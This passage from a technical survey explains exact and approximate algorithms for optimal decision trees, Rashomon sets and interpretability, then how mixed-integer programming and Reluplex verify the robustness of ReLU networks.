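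The programs also work through the subproblems in different orders. DL8.5 finishes one before it starts the next, while GOSDT keeps a queue and takes the most promising first. *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović, 2026) compares 18 search orders built into one program, CODT. The search completed its proofs fastest when it began with subproblems that had few data points and low bounds. These are quick to solve, and their results help to rule out larger ones. GOSDT's order, which favours large subproblems, was among the slowest, although Lin and colleagues had designed it for data with far fewer thresholds.

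All this storage takes memory, and in the same experiments GOSDT exceeded 32 gigabytes on every dataset at depth three. The experiments put GOSDT at a disadvantage because they used a yes-or-no feature for every possible threshold and a leaf penalty close to zero, which weakens its λ-based bounds. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes an exact search for trees that can pass difficult cases to a black-box model. This search also ran out of memory on the two largest datasets, so the trees it produced for them have no guarantee. CODT stores no solved subproblems, because exact repeats turned out to be rare in numerical data.

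### Shortcuts for the last two levels

Most of the subproblems in a search lie near the bottom of the tree, so solving small trees faster speeds up the whole search. MurTree, which Demirović and colleagues published in 2022, uses a special routine for trees of depth two. For each pair of yes-or-no features, it counts how many points of each class answer yes to both, then finds the counts for the other three combinations of answers by subtraction. It can then compute the errors of any depth-two tree from these counts without sorting the data into leaves again.

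In the XOR example, 20 people answer yes to x₁, and ten of them have the label yes. Ten of the 20 also answer yes to x₂, and none of those ten has the label yes. Subtraction leaves 20 − 10 = 10 people who answer yes to x₁ and no to x₂, of whom 10 − 0 = 10 have the label yes. This side of the tree therefore makes no errors, because everyone in the same leaf has the same label.

The table grows with the square of the number of features. A thousand features have about 500,000 pairs, which is manageable. Bean, one of the datasets in the 2026 comparison, has 211,966 distinct numerical values. If each possible threshold became a feature, the table would hold about 22 billion pairs.

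Once the first split of a depth-two tree is fixed, Brita and colleagues' program, ConTree, finds the best second split on both sides in a single pass per feature. It goes through the points in sorted order, moving them one at a time from the right leaf to the left and updating the class counts. Van der Linden and colleagues found that a routine based on this idea cut the running time on depth-two problems by 99.7 per cent compared with searching all the way down to single leaves.

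### Numerical features

Every gap between two neighbouring values of a numerical feature is a possible threshold. Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues calculate that the Concrete dataset, with only 1,030 rows and eight features, allows up to 139 billion combinations of features and thresholds at depth two. Many programs therefore consider only some of the thresholds, and they prove a tree optimal only among trees that use those thresholds.

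One common shortcut, which rules out any threshold between two neighbouring points of the same class, can exclude the most accurate tree. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset with two features where it lowers the best possible accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 per cent. Three exact programs, including DL8.5 and GOSDT, produced the same two figures. The tree with 92.2 per cent accuracy is provably optimal for the reduced set of thresholds but not for the original data.

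Quant-BnB (Mazumder, Meng and Wang, 2022) searches over all the thresholds. It first tries a few quantiles of each feature, such as the values below which a quarter, half or three quarters of the data lie. The results give bounds for the ranges in between, and the program subdivides the ranges it cannot yet discard.

ConTree uses a simpler bound. Suppose the best subtrees for a split at an income of 30,000 make 50 errors in total, while the incumbent makes 40. Moving the threshold past one person puts that person on the other side, which can remove at most one error. In general,

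errors(new threshold) ≥ errors(old threshold) − (number of people between them)

A threshold that beats the incumbent must therefore be more than ten people away, and ConTree can skip everything closer.

Two solved thresholds can also rule out all those between them. Suppose the left side of the lower threshold makes 25 errors and the right side of the higher one makes 20. Any threshold in between has all the data from both of these sides, still on the left and right respectively, so it makes at least 45 errors and cannot beat 40 either.

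A proof of optimality must show that the bounds are correct and that the program covers every possible tree. He (2025), in *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundation*, argues that many papers never establish the second part because they define the set of trees only in words. He ran Quant-BnB and ConTree on the same datasets and got trees with clearly different error counts, though both are supposed to solve the same problem. He suspects Quant-BnB is at fault, because a function in its code counts fewer possible trees than his own lower bound allows. By contrast, van der Linden and colleagues write that all optimal methods find the same solutions. They prove that their search covers every tree up to the depth limit, regardless of search order.

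### How deep the proofs go

The 2026 comparison shows current limits most clearly. Each program had up to 15 minutes per dataset and used the original numerical features, with no penalty for leaves. The table shows the seconds each program needed to find the best tree and prove it optimal. A dash means the program did not finish.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Distinct values | Quant-BnB, depth 3 | ConTree, depth 3 | CODT, depth 3 | ConTree, depth 4 | CODT, depth 4 |
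|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raisin | 900 | 7 | 6,289 | 61 | <1 | <1 | 98 | 259 |
| Segment | 2,310 | 18 | 14,910 | 70 | 2 | <1 | 297 | 516 |
| Wilt | 4,839 | 5 | 22,599 | 18 | <1 | <1 | 21 | 16 |
| Page | 5,473 | 10 | 9,082 | 627 | 4 | 1 | 633 | 727 |
| Room | 10,129 | 16 | 3,072 | – | 1 | <1 | 62 | 64 |
| Bean | 13,611 | 16 | 211,966 | – | 61 | 12 | – | – |
| Magic | 19,020 | 10 | 147,097 | – | 93 | 26 | – | – |
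| Skin | 245,057 | 3 | 765 | 284 | 8 | 4 | 170 | 230 |

CODT used several processor cores and the other two programs used one. On a single core, CODT was about as fast as ConTree.

The number of distinct values affects running time more than the number of rows does. Skin has 18 times as many rows as Bean, but so few distinct values that both newer programs finished it at depth four within four minutes. Adding a level to the tree greatly increases running time on every dataset. On Page, it increased ConTree's time from 4 seconds to 633.

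In 2025, Brita and colleagues described their new method, ConTree, as the first to find optimal trees of depth four in reasonable time on numerical data that was neither small nor simplified. In a 2026 comparison, almost every run beyond depth four still timed out.

Solvers can prove deeper trees optimal when the data has only yes-or-no features. In *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran DL8.5 on simplified versions of 51 datasets with fewer than 10,000 rows each. They list its trees as optimal up to depth eight, where the average run took 167 seconds. On larger datasets, DL8.5 finished only some of the runs at depth four and none at depth eight.

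Simplifying the features lowered training accuracy by more than finding the optimal tree raised it. At depth eight, DL8.5's optimal trees on the simplified features classified 95.9 per cent of the training data correctly on average. An approximate method that Zou and colleagues ran on the original numerical features reached 98.6 per cent.

### Greedy near the leaves

*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPLIT, an algorithm that searches exhaustively near the root and uses greedy splits further down. Greedy choices do most of their damage near the root, where they affect all the data, while most of the computation in an exact search happens at the lower levels.

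SPLIT runs GOSDT's search down to a lookahead depth that the user chooses. At that depth, it builds a greedy subtree for each subproblem and uses the subtree's objective value as both the lower and the upper bound, so the subproblem counts as solved. Once the search has settled the upper part of the tree, SPLIT replaces the greedy subtrees with optimal ones. Babbar and colleagues report that SPLIT is more than 100 times faster than exact methods. They also use it to approximate the Rashomon set, the set of all trees whose objective value is close to the best.

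SPLIT solves the XOR example even if it searches only the root exhaustively. When it tries x₁ there, the greedy step below picks x₂ and makes no errors. It would fail on a similar pattern with three features. Suppose the label is yes when an odd number of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are yes, and a fourth feature matches the label 60 per cent of the time. The best tree of depth three makes no errors. But if SPLIT puts x₁ at the root, the greedy step below picks the fourth feature, which gives 40 per cent errors and four leaves. Putting the fourth feature at the root gives the same error with only two leaves, so SPLIT chooses that instead. Even optimal subtrees below that root would make errors, because the two remaining levels cannot express a pattern of three features.

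SPLIT still guarantees a training objective no worse than that of a fully greedy tree built under the same limits, but this guarantee does not bound the tree's distance from the optimum. In their experiments, Babbar and colleagues also restricted the thresholds in advance, using a method that does not preserve optimality on the original numerical data.

### Stopping early

An exact search that runs out of time may return a poor tree. ConTree finishes the left side of each split before starting the right, so an interrupted run can return a tree that is good on one side and crude on the other. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, stopped ConTree after ten minutes at depth six. On the Bean dataset, its tree classified 58 per cent of the test data correctly, compared with 90 per cent for the greedy method C4.5.

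Their alternative, CA-ConTree, starts from the greedy tree and searches outwards. At each node it ranks the features and thresholds by the score that greedy methods use. The first round follows this ranking closely, and later rounds allow more and more departures from it in the choice of both feature and threshold. On Bean at depth six, CA-ConTree reached 91 per cent in the same ten minutes.

CA-ConTree will find the optimal tree and prove it optimal if it runs long enough. The early rounds cannot prove optimality because they skip thresholds on the assumption that the best subtree found so far is optimal. Only a round with no effective limit on departures can certify the result, and this rarely happens in practice. In the comparison by van der Linden and colleagues, CA-ConTree did not complete a proof within 15 minutes on any dataset, including one that ConTree and CODT solve in milliseconds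 at depth three.

CODT finds good trees early and can still prove optimality. Its standard search order divides the work evenly between the left and right sides of each split. With this order, CODT found the best trees under a time limit of all the programs tested, and its proofs at depths three and four took about as long as ConTree's. An interrupted run also gives a lower bound on the optimum, as in CORELS, but at greater depths these bounds rose too slowly to be very informative.

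ConTree also lets the user set in advance the largest acceptable gap between its tree and the best one. The program stops once it has proved that its tree is within that gap.

### Trees of depth eight

Zou and colleagues aim to build deep trees on very large datasets. Their method, MHABR, begins with a CART tree. It then tries different splits at the root and scores each one by building a CART tree on each side and adding up the errors. It keeps the best split, then moves down the tree and repeats the procedure at every node that has at least two levels below it. This replaces many of the greedy choices without having to solve a deep subproblem exactly.

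At depth two, MHABR's result is provably optimal, because the subtrees on either side of the root split have only one split each, and CART finds the best single split by checking every one. For deeper trees, the proof guarantees only that MHABR makes no more training errors than the CART tree it started from. MHABR skips nearby thresholds by the same rule as ConTree, but the rule is valid only when the error counts come from optimal subtrees. With CART's subtrees, the rule may skip the best threshold, and Zou and colleagues describe it as a heuristic in this case.

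On 42 small datasets where Quant-BnB finished at depth three, MHABR's training accuracy averaged about half a percentage point below the optimum. Zou and colleagues could not make the same comparison at depth four or eight because Quant-BnB did not finish.

These are the results at depth eight for four larger datasets, with a quarter of the rows held back for testing:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | CART, training accuracy | MHABR, training accuracy | CART, time | MHABR, time |
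|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avila | 10,430 | 10 | 76.8% | 93.2% | 0.05 s | 14 s |
| SUSY | 5,000,000 | 18 | 78.4% | 78.9% | 76 s | 22.6 hours |
| HIGGS | 11,000,000 | 28 | 69.5% | 70.2% | 3.6 min | 21.8 hours |
| WESAD | 60,807,600 | 8 | 80.3% | 85.4% | 4.9 min | 2.2 hours |

For the three largest datasets, Zou and colleagues used a version of their method that works on random samples of the data and stops its threshold search early. Their proof that the result is never worse than CART's covers the method without these shortcuts.

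## What a certificate of optimality shows about interpretability

When a solver such as GOSDT finishes, it has proved that no tree using the same yes-or-no features and depth limit has a lower sum of errors and leaf penalties on the training set than the tree it returns. If someone changes the features, the depth limit, the penalty or the data, the claim changes and needs a new proof.

The proof does not show that the tree will be accurate on new data, because an optimal tree can fit chance patterns in the training set. It also does not show that the features in the tree cause the outcome. Suppose the best tree for predicting hospital readmission splits on whether the patient owns a car. The split may help only because car owners tend to be younger, in which case giving patients cars would not change their risk of readmission. Nor does the proof show that people can understand the tree. The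 penalty counts leaves, and we need separate evidence that people find trees with fewer leaves easier to follow.

### Ruling out a whole class

A certificate can prove that no model of a given kind is accurate enough, which a heuristic search cannot do. If an exact solver proves that every five-leaf tree misclassifies at least 22 per cent of the training data, a hospital that can tolerate only 15 per cent must allow more leaves, collect other features or use another kind of model.

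One certificate gives a limit for every size of tree. If R* is the lowest possible objective, any tree T with K leaves satisfies

error(T) ≥ R* − λK

If R* = 0.25 and λ = 0.01, every five-leaf tree misclassifies at least 20 per cent of the training data, and any tree that misclassifies 15 per cent has at least ten leaves.

A greedy tree can make a problem look more complicated than it is. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows two trees for Monk 2, a classic test dataset. CART's greedy tree has 16 leaves, while GOSDT's has nine and is provably the best trade-off between accuracy and size.

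The negative claim also generalizes to new data better than the positive one. The tree of this kind with the lowest error rate in the whole population has, on average, the same error rate on a random training set. The solver's minimum can only be equal or lower, so on average it underestimates the lowest error rate that trees of this kind can achieve in the population. If the minimum is still too high on a large random sample, trees of this kind will very probably also fail on new cases from the same population. This last step is statistical and not part of the certificate.

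### Finding all the good trees

A proof that a decision tree is optimal does not rule out millions of others that are almost as good. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, a program that finds the Rashomon set. This set contains every tree whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times the optimum, where the user chooses the margin ε.

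TreeFARMS first runs GOSDT to find the optimum and calculates the threshold. It then runs a modified GOSDT with the incumbent's objective fixed at this threshold, and discards a partial tree only if the tree's lower bound exceeds the threshold. It also turns off two bounds that hold for optimal trees but not for near-optimal ones.

The XOR example from the previous section shows the difference. With λ = 0.02, the optimal objective value is 0.08. The lower bound for trees that start with x₃ is also 0.08, so a search for a single best tree can discard those trees immediately. With a margin of 25 per cent, the threshold is 0.10, so the search has to examine them further. Each side of the x₃ split needs four leaves to avoid errors, so the best such tree has an objective value of 0.16, and the search discards these trees.

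The Rashomon set here contains ten trees. Two have four leaves and split on x₁ and x₂, one in each order. The other eight each add a pointless split on x₃ to one of these leaves, giving an objective of 0.10. GOSDT's usual bounds would have removed these eight, because a final split that corrects no errors cannot be part of an optimal tree. All ten trees make the same predictions, so the size of a Rashomon set can greatly overstate how many different models it contains.

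Real sets can be too large to store tree by tree. But the number of errors can take only about as many values as there are records, so many subtrees have the same objective. TreeFARMS groups these subtrees and stores the ways of combining groups, which saves memory and computation.

The table shows results for a margin of 10 per cent and λ = 0.01, except for Car Evaluation (λ = 0.005) and Congressional Voting (a margin of 15 per cent). The number of trees is the running time multiplied by the reported number of trees per second.

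| Dataset | Records | Yes-or-no features | Trees in the set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Voting | 435 | 32 | 1 | 17 s |
| Car Evaluation | 1,728 | 15 | 21,000 | 3.5 min |
| FICO (credit risk) | 10,459 | 17 | 81,000 | 64 min |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | 265,000 | 3 s |
| Bar (coupon survey) | 1,913 | 15 | 5.1 million | 4.4 min |
| Monk 2 | 169 | 11 | 106 million | 46 s |
| Expensive Restaurant (coupon survey) | 1,417 | 15 | 440 million | 5.3 min |

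Monk 2 has the fewest records but over 100 million near-optimal trees. They don't all start with the same question, and the ten best differ widely in structure. Sampling finds very few of them. In the same 46 seconds, a Bayesian method that draws trees at random found 488 distinct trees, and most of the trees from this and the other sampling methods were not near-optimal.

### Checking that a feature matters

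Researchers often measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values among the records and seeing how much a model's error rises. The result applies only to that model. Once TreeFARMS has listed every good tree, one can compute the feature's importance in each and report the lowest and highest values. Every good tree relies on the feature if the lowest value is large, and none does if the highest is close to zero. In the XOR example, shuffling x₁ raises the expected error from zero to 50 per cent in all ten trees, while shuffling x₃ never raises it.

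Xin and colleagues calculated these ranges for trees within 5 per cent of the optimum. The Bar dataset is used to predict whether someone will accept a coupon for a bar. Two features, which record whether the person goes to bars one to three times or four to eight times, had by far the highest minimum and maximum values. All the good trees therefore depend heavily on how often people already go to bars. On COMPAS, features based on the number of prior offences were very important in some good trees.

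These claims hold for the chosen features, penalty and margin. For the Bar dataset, the researchers first used another model to select the 15 most important features, so the result doesn't cover the ones they left out. If two features carry the same information, some good trees will use one and some the other, so each may have a lowest importance of zero even though every good tree uses the information.

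With λ = 0.005 and a margin of 15 per cent, COMPAS has about 10¹² near-optimal trees, too many to hold in memory. TreeFARMS can instead sample trees uniformly from the set. In Xin and colleagues' tests, a quarter of the trees was usually enough to recover the ranges. But a sample can miss the most extreme trees, so its range may be too narrow and is no longer certified.

The full Rashomon set also shows how far conclusions depend on particular records. If someone removes a share s of the records, the new optimal tree is certain to be in the original set as long as the margin ε is at least 2s/R*. If the optimum R* is 0.35 and 1 per cent of the records are removed, a margin of 5.8 per cent is enough. Anything true of every tree in that set is therefore also true of the best tree after any such removal.

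### Optimal and greedy trees on new data

The largest comparison so far is *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024). It used 109 real datasets with two classes and between 250 and 100,000 rows. The researchers cut each numerical feature at ten quantiles and gave CART and an exact solver the same yes-or-no features. They chose the size of both kinds of tree by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-back parts of the training data.

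On separate test data, the optimal trees were more accurate by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Babbar and colleagues note that Demirović and colleagues had earlier found gaps of up to 10 points on some datasets.

Without a depth limit, CART was marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. This explains why earlier studies had different results. Most of those that found optimal trees better had limited CART to the same depth. Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2021), who often found CART better, let it grow to depth 30 but used a penalty that kept GOSDT's trees to an average of at most 3.4 leaves on any dataset.

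Van der Linden and colleagues found that the gap remained at depth three on three large datasets, the largest with 940,160 rows, although some researchers had expected it to close with more data. They also generated artificial data from random trees of depth three. With enough data, optimal trees reached 100 per cent accuracy, while CART limited to the same depth levelled off at 98 per cent. Without the depth limit, CART also reached 100 per cent, but used 11 leaves where eight were enough.

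On real data the difference in size was much greater. With 10,000 training rows from the Electricity dataset, CART needed over 100 leaves to match an optimal tree with eight. With more data, unrestricted CART became more accurate than the optimal trees of depth three, although some of its trees had tens of thousands of nodes.

Without tuning, optimal trees had the lowest training error but overfitted small training sets and did worse on test data than CART trees of the same depth. Tuning removed this effect. In experiments with artificial noise, tuned optimal trees were less sensitive to the noise than greedy ones.

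Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez are more sceptical. They doubt that better search will consistently beat greedy methods, because these often come close to the optimum. They cite Hu and colleagues, who stress that greedy methods sometimes produce "unquestionably suboptimal models". Both can be true, since a method that is usually close to the optimum can still fail badly on some datasets.

*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) tested a range of methods on 30 datasets with up to 19,000 rows. CART averaged 79.8 per cent accuracy with 175 leaves. The gradient-based NeuRules reached 79.3 per cent with 19 rules, and Pellegrina and Vandin's sampling method for rule lists reached 70.5 per cent with 15 rules.

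The benchmark did not include optimal trees, and a typical CART tree in it was far larger than any tree an exact solver can certify as optimal. The benchmark therefore doesn't contradict the comparison on 109 datasets, which also found that unrestricted CART is hard to beat. Exact search improves accuracy mainly when the tree has to be small.

### The case for models people can read

The best-known argument for insisting on a small tree comes from Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of CORELS, GOSDT and TreeFARMS, who in 2019 urged people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation added afterwards is a second, simpler model, and it can be wrong about the first. If it matches a lender's model for 90 per cent of applicants, the other 10 per cent get a false account of their decision, and no applicant can tell which group they are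 in. A small tree needs no second model. Babbar and colleagues add that users can follow all of its reasoning, look for flaws and decide whether to trust it. Vidal and Ferry quote a later paper by Rudin and colleagues to make a similar point, that when a model is understandable, its flaws are too.

Rudin and her co-authors also argue that making a model interpretable often doesn't reduce its accuracy. When many different models predict almost equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. The results for rule lists on the COMPAS data fit this argument.

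On many other datasets, interpretable models are less accurate. In the benchmark of 30 datasets, random forests, which combine many trees and are too large to read, averaged 86.6 per cent accuracy, while the best single set of rules reached 83.2 per cent with 143 rules. A certificate of optimality doesn't help predict this loss of accuracy, because it compares trees only with other trees.

Rules are readable only if their features are, and a rule about individual pixels explains very little. One solution is a concept bottleneck model, in which a neural network detects named attributes, such as features of a bird, and a simpler model uses them to classify the image. Researchers often use logistic regression for the second step and present its largest weights as the explanation. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found that this can be misleading, because much of the model's accuracy can come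 from attributes that a short list of top weights would leave out. On a small set of bird photographs, logistic regression was 88.5 per cent accurate with all the attributes but 74.2 per cent accurate when limited to as many as their rule-based model used.

### Size and comprehension

People may not understand a small model, even if its features are good. Vidal and Ferry call simplicity a "practical proxy for transparency", and van der Linden and colleagues say the field needs better measures that take interpretability into account.

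Some evidence from users supports small trees in general, whether or not anyone has proved them optimal. Babbar and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Piltaver and colleagues, which found a strong correlation between small trees and user comprehension. They also cite Zhou and colleagues (2018), who analysed people's ratings of how interpretable different trees were. People rated trees with fewer leaves as more interpretable, but among trees with the same number of leaves, they preferred deeper ones. Most exact solvers limit depth to make the search manageable, so they may exclude trees that people find easier to read.

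*Falling Trees* (2026) builds a different idea of readability into the search. In a falling tree, the leaves that branch off any path must go from higher to lower risk, so a doctor can identify the patients at highest risk after a few questions. The objective penalises each question where both answers lead to further questions, rather than each leaf, which favours deep, narrow trees that resemble rule lists.

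The accompanying program, GRAVITree, finds the whole Rashomon set of falling trees, so experts can choose among them instead of repeatedly asking for a new model. The rule that later leaves cannot have higher risks also narrows the search. Suppose a leaf near the top has a risk of 60 per cent and a later group of patients has an average risk of 70 per cent. However the tree divides that group, at least one leaf will have a risk of 70 per cent or more, which breaks the rule, so the program can discard the split that created the group.

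In the experiments, falling trees needed significantly fewer questions to identify high-risk cases than other interpretable models, with similar or better accuracy on test data. One example predicts which intensive-care patients will die, based on their worst measurements in the first 24 hours. The number of questions reflects a doctor's experience of using the tree better than the number of leaves does, but it does not measure whether doctors understand the tree.

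## Verifying a network with mixed-integer programming

A network verifier checks whether any input in a chosen region produces a forbidden output. One way to do this exactly is to write the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), as Bertsimas and Dunn did with decision trees, and give it to a general-purpose solver.

### The verification question

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) defines the problem for a network with one output, g(x). The region X is a box, meaning each input has a lower and an upper limit. The claim is that g(x) ≤ τ for every x in X and a fixed threshold τ, so the forbidden outputs are those above τ.

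Researchers have mostly asked this question about image classifiers. A classifier for handwritten digits scores each of the ten digits and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose it labels an image as a 7. To prove that no small change to the image alters the label, we define the region as all images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε, then show that no other digit scores higher than the digit 7 anywhere in the region. If this holds, the network is robust at that image. Any image in the region for which another digit scores higher is an adversarial example.

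The result depends heavily on ε. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that verifying with a very small ε shows little about real robustness. If ε is very large, the altered image may show a different digit, and then the network should change its answer.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, explain which questions a MILP can express exactly. Linear inequalities must describe the input region and the forbidden outputs, and the network must consist of linear and piecewise-linear steps. Weighted sums, convolutions and average pooling are all linear, so the difficulty lies in encoding the ReLUs.

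### Four inequalities for each ReLU

Take a ReLU with input z and output h = max(0, z). Suppose we know that z stays between a negative number l and a positive number u throughout the region. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0. Because h ≥ z, z cannot be positive. The last inequality becomes h ≤ z − l, which always holds for h = 0 because z is never below l.

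When a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, so h must equal z, and z cannot be negative. The inequality h ≤ u excludes nothing, since z is never above u. The neuron is therefore off when a = 0 and on when a = 1, and h has the correct value in both cases.

Many neurons don't need the binary variable. If u is zero or less, the neuron is off throughout the region and h = 0. If l is zero or more, it is always on and h = z. Both are linear equations, so only an unstable neuron, whose input can be negative or positive in the region, needs one.

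The full program combines these constraints with the limits on the inputs and one equation for each weighted sum. Tjeng and colleagues use a similar encoding for max pooling, which passes on the largest of several numbers. Each number gets a binary variable, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. A number needs no variable if its upper bound is below another number's lower bound, because it can't be the largest.

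### A network with two neurons

Consider the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The network's output is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its true maximum is therefore 0.5, so the claim "f never exceeds 0.6" holds. A verifier has to prove this without using the graph.

We first bound each neuron separately. The first neuron receives x, which lies between −1 and 1, so its output h₁ is between 0 and 1. The second receives x − 0.5, which lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output h₂ is between 0 and 0.5. These ranges give an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1 on h₁ − 2h₂. This bound is too high to prove the claim because it combines the value of h₁ at x = 1 with the value of h₂ at some x below 0.5.

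The MILP connects both neurons to the same x:

maximise h₁ − 2h₂, where −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ a₁, h₁ ≤ x + (1 − a₁)

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x − 0.5, h₂ ≤ 0.5a₂, h₂ ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5(1 − a₂)

a₁ and a₂ are each 0 or 1.

A solver first drops the last line and lets a₁ and a₂ take any value from 0 to 1. This relaxation is an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve. The two upper limits on h₁ are a₁ and x + 1 − a₁. h₁ can be largest when these limits are equal, which happens at a₁ = (x + 1)/2 and allows h₁ to reach (x + 1)/2. h₂ can be as low as 0 when x is at most 0.5, and must be at least x − 0.5 when x is larger. The relaxed maximum is therefore 0.75, at x = 0.5.

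This is better than 1 but still above 0.6. The relaxed solution is not a counterexample either, since it has h₁ = 0.75 at x = 0.5, where the real neuron outputs 0.5. The relaxation cannot settle the claim, so the solver splits on a₁:

- If a₁ = 0, then h₁ = 0 and x is at most 0. The output is −2h₂, which is at most 0.
- If a₁ = 1, then h₁ = x and x is at least 0. The output is x − 2h₂, which is at most 0.5, again at x = 0.5.

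The larger of the two bounds is 0.5, so f never exceeds 0.6. The solver didn't have to split on a₂ because maximising f means making h₂ as low as possible, and the relaxation already has the correct lower limit for h₂.

### Why l and u should be tight

For any unstable neuron, letting a take fractional values limits h to

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) proves that this upper bound on h, together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, is all that remains of the encoding. On a graph of h against z, the permitted points form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its area is u|l|/2, so halving both bounds cuts the area to a quarter.

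If we knew only that the inputs to the two neurons in f lie between −10 and 10, the relaxed maximum would be 5.25 instead of 0.75. With bounds of −100 and 100, it would be 50.25. The integer program would still give 0.5, but in a large network such weak bounds would rarely let the solver discard a branch.

Tighter bounds can also remove binary variables. If we restrict x to the range from 0 to 1, the first neuron is always on, and the relaxation gives 0.5 without splitting.

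However, the bounds must be valid. If we wrongly set u = 0.4 for the first neuron, the program would exclude every x above 0.4 and report a false maximum of 0.4.

### Reluplex

The first exact verifier to handle networks with hundreds of ReLUs came out of work on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had explored replacing a lookup table of over two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Simulated encounters could not rule out bad advice in untested situations.

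*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts from values that may violate some constraints and fixes the violations one by one. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't match. If the input is 0 and the output is 0.5, for example, it later changes one of the two. It splits a ReLU into an on case and an off case only after five such repairs. After splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs, the program could often show that the rest were stable.

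Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. These proofs took 7.8 hours in total. Another property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. It also found an input for which one network's advice contradicted the original table. Reluplex rounds its arithmetic for speed, so its proofs are not fully guaranteed to be correct.

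The researchers also tried eight simpler problems on Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver. Reluplex solved each within 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three in about a second each but did not solve the other five within four hours. However, their encoding used one very large constant for every neuron in place of l and u, so the poor result may reflect a weak encoding more than the limits of MILP.

### MIPVerify

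Other researchers had already written networks as MILPs when Tjeng and colleagues built MIPVerify. MIPVerify's main contribution was to put much more computation into tightening the bounds l and u. It starts with interval arithmetic, which bounds a weighted sum by taking the worst value of each term separately. If this doesn't show that a neuron is stable, MIPVerify solves linear programs to get tighter bounds. It computes the bounds only for the region around the image in question, and it keeps l and u separate, whereas several earlier encodings used the one with the larger absolute value on both sides.

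The researchers tested these choices by removing them one at a time. The network was a small convolutional classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and each pixel could change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are averages per image:

| Version | Finding bounds | Main search | Linear programs solved in the search | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MIPVerify | 3.4 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 | 0% |
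| No interval arithmetic first | 7.7 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds computed for all possible images | 1.5 s, plus an hour once | 56 s | 650 | 0.5% |
| Same limit on both sides | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 | 3% |

Using the same limit on both sides of a neuron's input range made verification about 1,300 times slower. It can also weaken the relaxation. In the network f, the second neuron's input lies between −1.5 and 0.5. Widening that range to −1.5 to 1.5 lowers the relaxed minimum of f from −0.5 to −1, further from the true minimum of 0.

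MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that fools a small digit classifier, although the times for Reluplex came from an earlier study. It also determined whether each MNIST test image had an adversarial example for the convolutional network in the table, which took about ten hours on eight processors. Exactly 4.38 per cent of the images either had an adversarial example or were misclassified from the start. Previously, a strong attack called projected gradient descent had shown that the figure was at least 4.11 per cent, and an incomplete verifier had shown that it was at most 5.82 per cent.

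The attack missed more when larger changes were allowed. For a network trained to withstand changes of 0.4, the attack succeeded on 39.2 per cent of images, but the true figure was 49.0 per cent. Someone who relied on the attack alone would have overestimated the network's robustness by almost ten percentage points.

### How cost grows with unstable neurons

Tjeng and colleagues give two reasons why their method works on large networks. First, most ReLUs are stable when the input can change only slightly. Second, the bounds rule out many wrong labels before the main search, because the network cannot output a label whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest. The table shows averages per image. The last network classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, where each pixel can change by up to 8/255. The others classify MNIST digits, where each pixel can change by up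 to 0.1.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One layer | Provable bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |
| Small convolutional | Provable bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | Provable bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
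| Residual | Provable bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 s |

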